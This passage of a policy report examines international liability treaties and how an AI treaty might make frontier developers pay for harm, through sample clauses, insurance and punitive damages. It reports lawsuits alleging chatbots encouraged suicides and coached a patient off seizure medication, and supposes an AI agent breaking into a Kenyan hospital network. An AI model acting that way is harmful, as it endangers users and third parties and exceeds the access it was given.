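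To take effect, the revised convention needed 12 member states with a combined 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo, and four of those states had to have large merchant fleets. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified together in April 2026, five years later than the EU had hoped. IMO's *HNS.2/Circ.17* (2026) gives their combined cargo for 2025 as 27.8 million tonnes, out of a final total of 49.5 million. The eight earlier members therefore had only about half of the 40 million tonnes needed. The last condition was met on 29 May, and IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026) set the starting date of 29 November 2027.

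Finland became the thirteenth member of the HNS Convention in June, according to the IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026). Most members are European, and neither the United States nor China has joined. The convention will therefore protect few of the world's coasts when it takes effect, 31 years after governments adopted the first version.

### The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol

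Parties to the Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms spent six years negotiating rules on liability. Many developing countries wanted strict liability in the treaty, while exporting countries wanted to leave civil claims to national law. In October 2010 they adopted a compromise, the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which took effect in March 2018 after 40 ratifications.

The supplementary protocol relies mainly on public authorities. It applies when a modified organism that came from abroad causes significant damage to biological diversity:

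1. The "operator", meaning whoever controls the organism, must tell the authorities, assess the damage and take reasonable steps to contain or repair it. National law decides whether this is the developer, importer, grower or someone else.
2. The authority identifies the operator responsible and decides what it must do.
3. If the operator fails to act, the authority can do the work and recover the cost.

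Article 12 deals with lawsuits. Each party must have rules in its national law that address the damage, but it can use its existing law, write special rules or combine the two. If it writes special rules, they must deal "as appropriate" with questions such as whether liability is strict and who is liable. The treaty leaves the answers to the parties, along with caps and insurance, and creates no fund.

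This is firmer than a duty to consider acting, because a party with no applicable law would be in breach. A country with an ordinary law of negligence could still join without changing what a farmer had to prove in court. Joining mainly changes the legal powers of public authorities. Japan amended its law on modified organisms in 2017, before joining, so that the government could order a company to repair damage.

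More than 50 parties have joined the supplementary protocol, but the United States, Canada and Argentina, which are among the largest growers of modified crops, cannot join because they are outside the Cartagena Protocol. Six large biotechnology companies also agreed privately to pay to repair damage their own products cause to biological diversity, with arbitration to decide claims. The supplementary protocol has attracted members, but unlike the oil funds, it has no record of compensating victims.

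### What explains the difference?

| Treaty | Did the industry want it? | Could companies insure the loss? | Did a disaster come first? | Was the activity narrow? | Did it require new civil liability rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Yes | Yes, up to the cap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | Yes | Only in part | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hazardous cargo | Shipowners more than cargo receivers | Yes, up to the cap | Smaller ones | No | Yes |
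| Lugano | No | Doubtful without a cap | Yes | No | Yes |
| Basel | No | Partly | Yes | Fairly | Yes |
| Kiev | Little sign of it | Yes, up to the cap | Yes | Fairly | Yes |
| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur | It preferred national law | Left to each party | No | Yes | No, if existing law was adequate |

A prior disaster explains the least. It can prompt governments to negotiate, but it does not make them ratify years later. The *Torrey Canyon* spill led to the oil conventions, but the treaty that followed the Baia Mare spill has only one ratification. The Lugano Convention followed a 1986 chemical fire near Basel that poisoned the Rhine, and the Basel protocol followed scandals over waste dumped in Africa, but neither has taken effect. The main nuclear conventions, by contrast, were already more than 20 years old when Chernobyl exploded.

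The oil conventions covered a narrow activity and insurable losses, while the Lugano Convention did not, which helps explain why oil succeeded and Lugano failed. But the Kiev Protocol also had a limited scope, with liability caps that insurers could price, and it never took effect. Many states joined the nuclear liability conventions even though insurance covers only a small part of the damage from a serious accident. A narrow scope and insurable losses probably make a liability convention workable but give governments little reason to join.

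Industry support better explains which treaties took effect. Tanker owners and oil companies feared a different law in every port, and they set up voluntary compensation schemes before the conventions took effect. Reactor suppliers wanted protection from lawsuits abroad. Factory owners and waste exporters had much less to gain from the Lugano, Basel and Kiev treaties, which would have exposed them to more claims. But industry support cannot explain why the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol took effect, since biotechnology companies did not need it.

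States' reluctance to change their own tort law, the rules on compensating people for harm, would explain why that protocol took effect, since it required little change. It is also consistent with the failure of the three other treaties and with the American decisions on oil and nuclear liability. But it cannot explain why so many states changed their law for oil.

Together, the last two explanations fit all seven cases. Governments have rewritten their liability rules when an important industry gained from uniform ones, and have otherwise joined only when they could keep most of their existing rules. The hazardous cargo convention, which has taken three decades, is a mixed case because shipowners were used to the model but cargo receivers faced new reports and levies. Seven cases are too few to prove the pattern, and it is easier to see what an industry wanted once the result is known. The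 pattern does account for Kiev, where there had been a recent disaster, liability was capped and insurers took part in the negotiations, but no industry needed the treaty.

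## How could an AI treaty encourage lawsuits against developers?

An AI treaty could call on governments to review their liability laws, specify what those laws must contain, or set the liability rules directly. How much each approach would add depends on what people harmed by AI can already claim, which differs widely between countries as of December 2026.

### Europe's two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two laws on compensation for harm, including harm from AI. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

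The proposal failed. One European Parliament committee called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In February 2025 the Commission said it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that this came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI rules in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission published formal notice of the withdrawal in October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

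The other proposal became law as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but a major update can turn an older AI system into a new product, so developers cannot rely on this exemption for long.

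Claimants must still prove a defect, their damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

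An AI treaty could help claimants even if it had no article on liability, because of the rule on mandatory safety requirements. If the treaty required tests before release and the EU made those tests a legal product safety requirement, a victim could point to a test the developer had not run, and the developer would have to show that its model was not defective.

But the directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of personal data. A hospital that had to close could not recover its losses. A company also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that may often apply to frontier AI. EU states can narrow that defence for particular products.

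Governments have been slow to pass the necessary national laws. In early November only Hungary and Croatia had finished, and 13 of the 27 member states had made no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not even published a draft by 4 December. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI as products too. Its final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

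### Lawsuits in the United States

American claimants rely mostly on general state law about negligence and defective products. The table lists some of the main cases.

| Case | Allegation | Outcome or latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A chatbot contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old | A judge let product liability claims proceed in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
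| Bartz v. Anthropic | The company used pirated books | Settled for $1.5 billion in 2025 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | OpenAI denies the claim and blames misuse of its product |
| Joshi v. OpenAI | ChatGPT enabled a mass shooting at Florida State University | The widow of a victim has sued |
| Wan v. OpenAI | ChatGPT planned a patient's withdrawal from epilepsy medicine | Filed in October 2026 |

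Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several other suits against OpenAI over suicides and violence. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that eight states have sued separately over harm to users. The settlements show that AI companies will sometimes pay to end a case, but they do not resolve the main legal questions. The cases in the table also concern authors, users or people whom a user attacked, so they do not test who pays when an AI agent damages a stranger's computers in another country.

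Since January 2026, California has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI acted autonomously, and has allowed people harmed by breaches of its companion chatbot rules to sue the operator. But California and New York left enforcement of their frontier AI laws to state officials and gave victims no new right to sue.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. The RISE Act, introduced in the Senate the same year, would instead protect developers from some claims over AI tools used by professionals, provided the developers published technical information about their models. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A treaty that relied on American state law would therefore depend on rules the federal government may try to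 remove.

### What do the draft treaties say?

None of the 15 articles in the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies deals with civil liability or gives anyone a right to compensation. But the draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, including lawsuits, and void any contract that stopped employees from reporting violations to the treaty's agency or to a government. These protections could bring out evidence that later helps someone suing a developer.

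The omission fits the draft's purpose, since its authors expect superintelligence to kill everyone, which would make compensation useless. Scholefield and colleagues rely mainly on audits and the power to pause development. Under a treaty like theirs, companies would keep releasing powerful models, so people could still be harmed and want compensation. The Paris declaration of November 2026 promised to clarify responsibility for large-scale harm but proposed no rules.

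### One harm, three clauses

In a hypothetical case, a California company with $100 billion in assets trains a frontier model. A Singapore company with $20 million in assets uses it to build an agent that collects medicine prices. The agent breaks into the network of a Kenyan hospital group and corrupts patient records. Some patients receive the wrong treatment, the hospitals close for nine days, and the damage comes to $300 million. The United States, Singapore and Kenya have all joined an AI treaty.

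The wording of the three clauses below is illustrative and is not from any official draft. A "covered model" is one trained above the treaty's compute threshold.

#### A duty to consider

> **Sample wording:** Each Party shall consider adopting or strengthening laws on civil liability for harm caused by covered models, and shall publish its conclusions and reasons every two years.

Like Article 19 of the tobacco convention, this clause requires governments only to consider acting, although they would also have to publish their reasons. The Kenyan victims would have to rely on existing law. They would probably have to show a Kenyan court that one of the companies had been careless, and the records were in California and Singapore. If they won only against the Singapore company, they could recover at most $20 million, less than 7 per cent of their losses.

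They could instead sue in California. A Lebanese couple sued OpenAI there in October 2026 over their son's death (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). A Canadian mother has also sued OpenAI there over her daughter's death (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). But American judges can dismiss a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. A New York judge dismissed claims over the Bhopal gas disaster for this reason in 1986, and the claims went to India instead.

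#### Required elements of national law

> **Sample wording:** Each Party shall ensure that, under its law:
>
> (a) the developer of a covered model is liable, without proof of fault, for any death, injury or property damage the model causes, and for the cost of restoring essential services it disrupts, and may recover a fair share from other responsible companies;
>
> (b) courts can order companies to disclose test results, incident reports and activity logs, and shall presume that the model caused the harm if a company withholds them or the developer skipped a test required by this Treaty;
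>
> (c) developers hold insurance or other financial security of at least $1 billion; and
>
> (d) its courts enforce final judgments under this Article from the courts of the Party where the harm occurred, unless the claimant won by fraud or the defendant had no fair chance to respond.

Under the treaty, the Kenyan victims could sue the developer in Kenya without proving carelessness. The court could demand the agent's logs, and if the developer refused, it would have to prove that its model had not caused the harm. The required insurance would cover the full $300 million. If the developer refused to pay, a Californian court would have to enforce the judgment. The developer, rather than the victims, would then have to argue with the Singapore company about whose mistake it was.

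The second clause would require far more legislation than the first. Most American liability law belongs to the states, so Congress would have to override it or persuade 50 legislatures to change it. The EU's experience is also discouraging. The Commission withdrew one directive on AI claims because it foresaw no agreement among governments, and most of those governments have been slow to implement the other, even though they share a parliament and a court. Eversheds Sutherland points out that Finland and Sweden also changed the wording, letting claimants use the presumptions when proof is difficult rather than "excessively" difficult. Treaty parties with no common court would probably diverge further.

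Negotiators could therefore drop strict liability and keep the duties to disclose evidence and enforce judgments. Kenyan claimants would again have to prove fault, but they would have the records they needed. Dropping strict liability would leave more national law intact, which seems to have helped other liability treaties attract members.

#### Uniform liability and a fund

> **Sample wording:**
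>
> 1. The developer of a covered model is liable, without proof of fault, for harm the model causes in any Party, up to $10 billion per incident. The developer shall insure this liability.
>
> 2. A Compensation Fund shall pay proven claims when they exceed this limit, the developer cannot pay, or the developer cannot be identified. Total compensation shall not exceed $50 billion per incident. Developers shall finance the Fund in proportion to the computing power they use.
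>
> 3. Only the courts of the Party where the harm occurred may hear claims. Every Party shall enforce their final judgments.

Under this clause, the victims would claim against the Californian developer and its insurer, which would pay the full $300 million. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the fund would pay. The same rules would apply if the agent had damaged hospitals in France.

This resembles the system for oil spills, with liability capped at an amount companies could insure. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a related system modelled on the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers would have limited, strict and exclusive liability for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused or "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. Exclusive liability means victims could not sue other companies in the supply chain.

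### How would the clauses handle the difficulties of AI?

| Difficulty | Duty to consider | Required elements | Uniform liability and fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving cause | Existing law applies | Courts can demand records and presume cause | Victims must still show that a covered model did the harm |
| Several companies in the chain | Victims must choose whom to sue | The developer pays first and recovers from others | The developer or fund pays |
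| Openly released models | Existing exemptions remain | The developer is liable but may have no logs | The fund pays if nobody can identify the developer |
| Foreign defendants | Existing law applies | Parties enforce each other's judgments | The same |
| Damage larger than assets | No change | Insurance covers at least $1 billion | Compensation stops at $50 billion |

These clauses would do little about a developer based outside the treaty countries with no assets in any of them. Treaty countries could require such a developer to buy insurance before selling in their markets, as countries in the oil-spill liability system do with foreign tankers. That would work for a company that wanted customers there, but it would not cover an AI agent that reached those countries without being sold in them.

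Proving what caused the harm can be difficult even with complete records. The user, the hospital's weak security and the agent's instructions may all have contributed. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that any harm resulted from the teenager's own misuse or unauthorised use of ChatGPT. A developer could also argue that a criminal would have obtained the same help from another company's model. The treaty would have to specify whether a substantial contribution to the harm is enough to make a developer liable.

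Openly released models are harder still, because anyone who has downloaded one can change it and run it privately. The EU directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so courts would have to decide whether a company that gives away a model to attract customers is acting commercially. A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's liability. These rules help when a business uses the model but not when an anonymous hacker does.

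A treaty that made the original developer liable forever for every altered copy would probably end most open releases of covered models, but a complete exemption would leave victims with nothing. As a compromise, the treaty could hold the developer liable only for dangers that its required tests should have revealed before release, including the danger that someone would remove the safeguards. The fund could compensate victims for the remaining harms.

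### When damage exceeds a company's assets

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage in a given year. The expected loss to society is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

A company with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that. The amount it expects to pay is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

If a safety measure that removed the risk cost $300 million, society would gain if the company bought it, but the company would lose $200 million. Strict liability does not fix this, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof".

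The $10 billion cap in the third clause would make the incentive even weaker. The company's own expected payment would fall to $10 million, and its contributions to the fund would depend on how much computing power it used rather than how careful it was. The clause would therefore be better at compensating victims of medium-sized accidents than at preventing catastrophes. Negotiators could partly fix this by removing the cap for any company that skipped a required test or hid its results, but that company could still lose no more than its assets.

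Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, finds that the largest technology companies could easily pay $20 billion, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller frontier developers might not be able to. Damage of $1 trillion would take nearly all of the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which is roughly $1.1 trillion.

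### Weil's punitive damages

The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a model caused a smaller accident linked to a much larger danger, a court could add punitive damages for the risk the company had taken. Someone must have suffered harm in the accident to be able to sue, even though people often call these accidents near misses.

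In the example, the company's expected payment is $900 million below the expected loss to society. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a small accident. To close the gap, the punitive damages after that accident would have to be

$900 million ÷ 0.1 = $9 billion

The company could afford that, so it would now have a reason to spend $300 million on the safety measure.

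Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) criticises the proposal because nobody has used punitive damages in this way and doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary compensation. If the small accident did $50 million of damage, the $9 billion award would be 180 times that amount. In a 2007 case against Philip Morris, the court also ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. A company could argue even more strongly against punishment for a catastrophe that never happened.

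The calculation also depends on probabilities that nobody knows. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $900 million, and a $9 billion award would be ten times too large. Trout also doubts that companies would learn much from such an indirect signal. A developer might stop the small accidents without removing the underlying danger, and some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first.

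A treaty could avoid some of the constitutional difficulty by replacing punitive damages with a fee, set in advance by law and paid into the compensation fund after specified kinds of accident. The treaty body would then have to estimate the chance of disaster for a whole class of models, instead of courts estimating it in each case.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a company pay towards a possible accident before it happens. An insurer can charge risky developers more, inspect their work, demand safety measures or refuse to cover them. But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, because someone else will pay. This is known as moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect.

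Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund his research, thinks they could do so for frontier AI, but only with help from governments. He estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. Existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so most catastrophic risks from AI are uninsured. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that some insurers are adding exclusions for AI, while others, including a unit of Munich Re, have started to sell policies for it.

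Trout recommends requiring developers to insure only against catastrophes, leaving ordinary accidents to the market. Ideally, the major developers would jointly own one specialist insurer that covered them all. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, because all would pay for a disaster caused by any one of them. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since that would leave the risk with the developer.

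Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for losses above what private insurers can cover, and charge premiums based on risk. In the example, private cover for the first $20 billion would cost about $20 million a year before expenses. The government would charge about $980 million a year for the rest, so the developer would pay the full expected loss of $1 billion every year. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the premiums could be collected before any accident. But if they did not fall when a company became safer, they would work as a tax on development and give the company no reason to improve.

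Insurers have no long record of AI accidents to help them set that price. Critics of regulation by insurance also point to cases in which insurers have underpriced risk to win customers, relied on superficial compliance checks or encouraged clients to hide information. *Acting with AI* argues that insurance determines who pays but not who is responsible, and that it creates moral hazard unless liability depends on whether companies take real precautions. A treaty could address some of these problems by making insurers use the results of the required safety tests. The parties would also need similar insurance rules, or developers could move to the country with the cheapest cover.

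### Would lawsuits come too late?

Compensation is useless if a catastrophe destroys the courts or the people who would claim it. Even after a smaller disaster, a ruling could take years, and the developer might have replaced the model several times by then. A company racing a rival may also care more about losing its lead than about a lawsuit it might face in five years. These are good reasons not to use liability in place of tests and limits on training.

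But the prospect of a lawsuit can change what companies do before a disaster. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after several families had sued. Politicians and regulators were also pressing it to act. Claimants can also ask for more than money. The Lebanese couple want limits on children's access to ChatGPT until someone independent has verified that it is safe.

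Lawsuits can also make company documents public, as they did with tobacco. In the Wan case, the family is using a document that OpenAI had already published, the Model Spec, which tells its models how to behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the Model Spec treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a stricter safeguard. Other companies may decide to publish less as a result, and a settlement can keep internal records secret. A treaty could counter both effects by requiring developers to publish their safety rules and to send regulators evidence of serious danger even when a case settles.

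Liability can also deter useful work. Suppose a medical model would bring patients benefits worth $500 million, cause $100 million in harm and earn its developer $80 million. Society would gain $400 million, but the developer would lose $20 million if it had to pay for all the harm, so it might not release the model. Insurance would not help, because the premiums would have to cover the harm too. Large companies could absorb such losses more easily than small ones, so broad liability might strengthen the leading developers.

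This worry is strongest for ordinary products, where customers and reputation already give companies some reason to be careful. Trout finds much less need for compulsory insurance there than for large-scale accidents that hurt outsiders. The second model clause could likewise leave a chatbot's everyday mistakes to national law and reserve strict liability for serious harm to people who never chose to use the model, such as the patients in the Kenyan hospitals.

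## Do health and environmental treaties change outcomes?

Trade bans, inspections and liability funds are worth negotiating only if the treaties that contain them change outcomes. This is hard to establish, mainly because governments choose whether to join. Those that already intend to act are often the most willing to ratify, which researchers call a selection effect. Parties may therefore do better than other states even if the treaty made no difference. Smoking and pollution were also changing before the treaties began, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

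Comparing countries that join a treaty with countries that stay out can overstate the treaty's effect if outcomes were already improving faster in the countries that joined. Suppose that 30 per cent of adults smoke in both groups at the start, and that ten years later 24 per cent smoke in the countries that joined and 27 per cent in those that stayed out, a difference of three percentage points. If smoking had already been falling by 0.5 points a year in the first group and 0.3 in the second, those trends alone would have brought the figures to 25 and 27 per cent. The remaining one point might be due to the treaty, but it could also be due to a new health minister who would have raised tobacco taxes anyway.

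Researchers have several ways to estimate what would have happened without a treaty. In an interrupted time series, they extend the earlier trend and look for a break when the treaty begins. In other studies, they predict each country's outcomes from its income, politics and industry, or simulate outcomes without the treaty. Each method requires an assumption about how outcomes would have changed without the treaty, and researchers often disagree about which one to make.

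### A synthesis of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined research on treaties from many fields. Of the 24,096 records screened, 224 were studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 of those gave enough detail to combine, yielding 199 estimates for 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

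In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic credit. If so, the convention may have attracted governments whose records were worsening anyway, and may not have caused the increase.

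The synthesis supports a narrower claim than its title. An estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero may mean that the treaty failed or that the studies were too weak to detect its effect. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough. The analysis covers 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, or about 0.02 per cent. An average across a field can also hide a treaty that worked.

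### Two answers on tobacco

Studies of the WHO tobacco convention reach conflicting conclusions, partly because they tested different things. *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino et al., 2017) tested whether the policies in the convention reduce smoking. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier et al., 2019) tested whether the convention itself changed how much people smoke worldwide. *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz et al., 2024) looked for a change in smoking after each country ratified.

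| Study | Countries | Outcome | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely and colleagues | 126 | Smoking rate, 2005–2015 | Countries that adopted fewer measures | 0.94 points lower for each added measure |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 71 | Cigarettes per adult, 1970–2015 | Earlier trend, and a prediction from national data | No significant change worldwide |
| Paraje and colleagues | 170, without China | Smoking under age 25; quitting at 45–59 | Trend in the ten years before ratification | Youth smoking rate 7.5% lower after ten years |

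Gravely and colleagues counted how many of five measures each country had brought up to WHO's highest standard between 2007 and 2014: tobacco taxes, smoke-free laws, packet warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting. Each additional measure was associated with a fall of 1.57 percentage points in the smoking rate, or 0.94 after the researchers adjusted for income, region and treaty membership. The association was similar in countries outside the convention, but there were only ten of them. Countries that pass strict laws may also have publics that are already turning against smoking, so the laws may not explain all of the fall. Three of the seven authors worked for WHO.

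Hoffman and colleagues used data covering more than 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and they found no sign that it fell faster after governments adopted the tobacco convention in 2003. They got the same result when they measured from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year each country became bound.

The global average combined opposite results for richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while adults in poorer countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. Rising incomes in poorer countries could also explain the difference.

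The two findings are compatible. Gravely and colleagues point out that a treaty has to work in two steps: governments adopt a measure, and the measure then reduces smoking. Their results support the second step. Progress on the first was slow, because 51 of the 126 countries still had no measure at the highest standard in 2014 and only one had all five. Across all the countries, the number of measures at that standard rose from 31 to 131, or about 0.8 per country. Multiplied by the adjusted effect, that gives

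0.8 × 0.94 ≈ 0.75 percentage points

over the decade. If the treaty caused half of those measures, its own contribution was less than 0.4 points. Hoffman and colleagues could not have detected so small a change. Five years after adoption, world consumption would have had to differ from their prediction by 364 cigarettes per adult per year, or about 18 packets, to fall outside the model's 95 per cent range.

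Some evidence suggests that the convention also helped with the first step. In *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, Hiilamo and Glantz (2021) found that the longer a country had been a party, the more likely it was to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings, even after controlling for its earlier policies, income and administrative capacity.

Paraje and colleagues go further and credit the convention with 24 million fewer smokers under 25 after ten years. Their estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.4 million to 47.6 million. In the 23 countries that also raised tobacco taxes substantially, the youth smoking rate fell 21.8 per cent below the earlier trend, compared with 7.1 per cent elsewhere.

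Paraje and colleagues criticise the 2019 study by Hoffman and colleagues for using 2003 as its main starting point, when only five countries had ratified, and for relying on trends from as far back as 1970. The first criticism has limited force, because Hoffman and colleagues also tested each country's own starting date. Paraje and colleagues' own data include modelled estimates that statisticians used to fill gaps between surveys, which can smooth away the sudden breaks the method is designed to detect. They acknowledge this problem but found similar results in the 65 countries with the best surveys.

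The studies also disagree about where smoking fell. Hoffman and colleagues found the greatest improvement in rich countries, whereas Paraje and colleagues found that the decline in youth smoking slowed there after ratification. In China, which Paraje and colleagues analysed separately, the youth smoking rate rose from 10.7 to 13.1 per cent in the decade after ratification. The treaty probably had a modest effect on young people in some countries, but neither before-and-after study can separate its effect from that of a government's decision to take tobacco more seriously, which may have led the government to ratify.

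### Would CFCs have disappeared anyway?

Parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article by the environmental news site Earth.Org. These chemicals last for decades, so the atmosphere responds slowly. By 2020, chlorine in the lower atmosphere was about 11 per cent below its 1993 peak. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

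In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without controls on ozone-depleting chemicals. They estimated that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been destroyed by 2065 if production had grown by 3 per cent a year. Production would increase tenfold between 1987 and 2065 at that rate, but only slightly more than double at 1 per cent. The simulation shows how dangerous unlimited production would have been, but the treaty itself probably prevented less damage than this, because governments that saw the ozone layer disappearing would have restricted CFCs even without it.

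Some economists think the first cuts owed little to the Montreal Protocol. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) found that countries' cuts in the late 1980s matched what each would have made in its own interest. *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, a related working paper by Sandler and Murdoch, attributes most of the differences between countries to national income and two measures of their preferences.

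Wagner (2009) objected in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?* that many of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the record, and that they showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the UN. With the reported figures, the simple relationship between income and cuts disappeared. Murdoch and Sandler replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* (2009) that policymakers had the estimated figures at the time and would have acted on them. This reply supports using the estimates as evidence of what governments believed, but doesn't establish that they accurately measure how far emissions fell.

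In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol had a real effect. Studies of the late 1980s cannot rule out such an effect, because developing countries did not face limits on CFCs until 1999, and the protocol's trade bans and fund were meant mainly to get those countries to join.

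The other common explanation, that substitutes were cheap and producers were few, is partly right, but the treaty helped create the market for substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as governments prepared to negotiate. In March 1988, six months after governments adopted the protocol, DuPont announced that it would stop making the main CFCs. A scientific panel had confirmed widespread ozone loss days earlier, so both the science and the treaty gave DuPont reason to stop. The protocol probably made the phase-out faster and extended it to more countries, but nobody can say how much of the 98 per cent is due to it.

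### Climate and mercury

The evidence on the climate treaties is weaker. *Has the Paris Agreement Shaped Emission Trends?* (2025), a study of 106 middle-income countries, reviews earlier research and calls the agreement's real effect on emissions uncertain. World emissions have continued to rise since 2015. In its 2025 review, the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8 degrees of warming this century under current policies, down from 3–3.5 degrees when governments adopted the agreement. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper in the 2010s, which would have lowered the forecast even without the agreement, although national climate plans may have increased demand for them.

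*Change Point Estimation in Panel Data with Time-Varying Individual Effects* (2018) identifies breaks in the relationship between energy use and carbon dioxide emissions in 1997, 2004 and 2007, and links all three to steps in the Kyoto Protocol. But the paper's purpose is to demonstrate a statistical method, and the breaks were linked to the protocol only after the method had found their dates. Other events in the same years could also be matched to them.

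The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr dealt with selection more directly in 2012. They used membership of the International Criminal Court to help predict which countries would accept Kyoto limits, because joining the court suggests a willingness to accept international rules but should not itself affect emissions. They found that Kyoto limits cut a country's own emissions by about 7 per cent. Emissions from what its people consumed did not fall, because the country imported more goods from places without limits.

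It is too early to judge whether the Minamata Convention has reduced mercury pollution. Ari Feinberg and colleagues reported in 2024 that mercury in the air over the Northern Hemisphere fell by about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2020. The convention took effect only in 2017, so it can have caused little of that fall, except where governments acted on it before it was binding.

The parties to such treaties also evaluate the agreements themselves. *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement* (Selin and Selin, 2026) compares how they do this under seven treaties on ozone, long-lasting chemicals, mercury and climate. It describes the evaluations as political processes in which governments pursue their own interests as well as shared ones. Governments choose and interpret the indicators, so outside researchers need access to the same data.

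### Which features seem to matter?

The evidence is strongest for treaties that promote a specific policy that already works at national level, such as a high tobacco tax. A treaty can spread such a policy to more countries, but it cannot make up for not knowing what effect a policy has.

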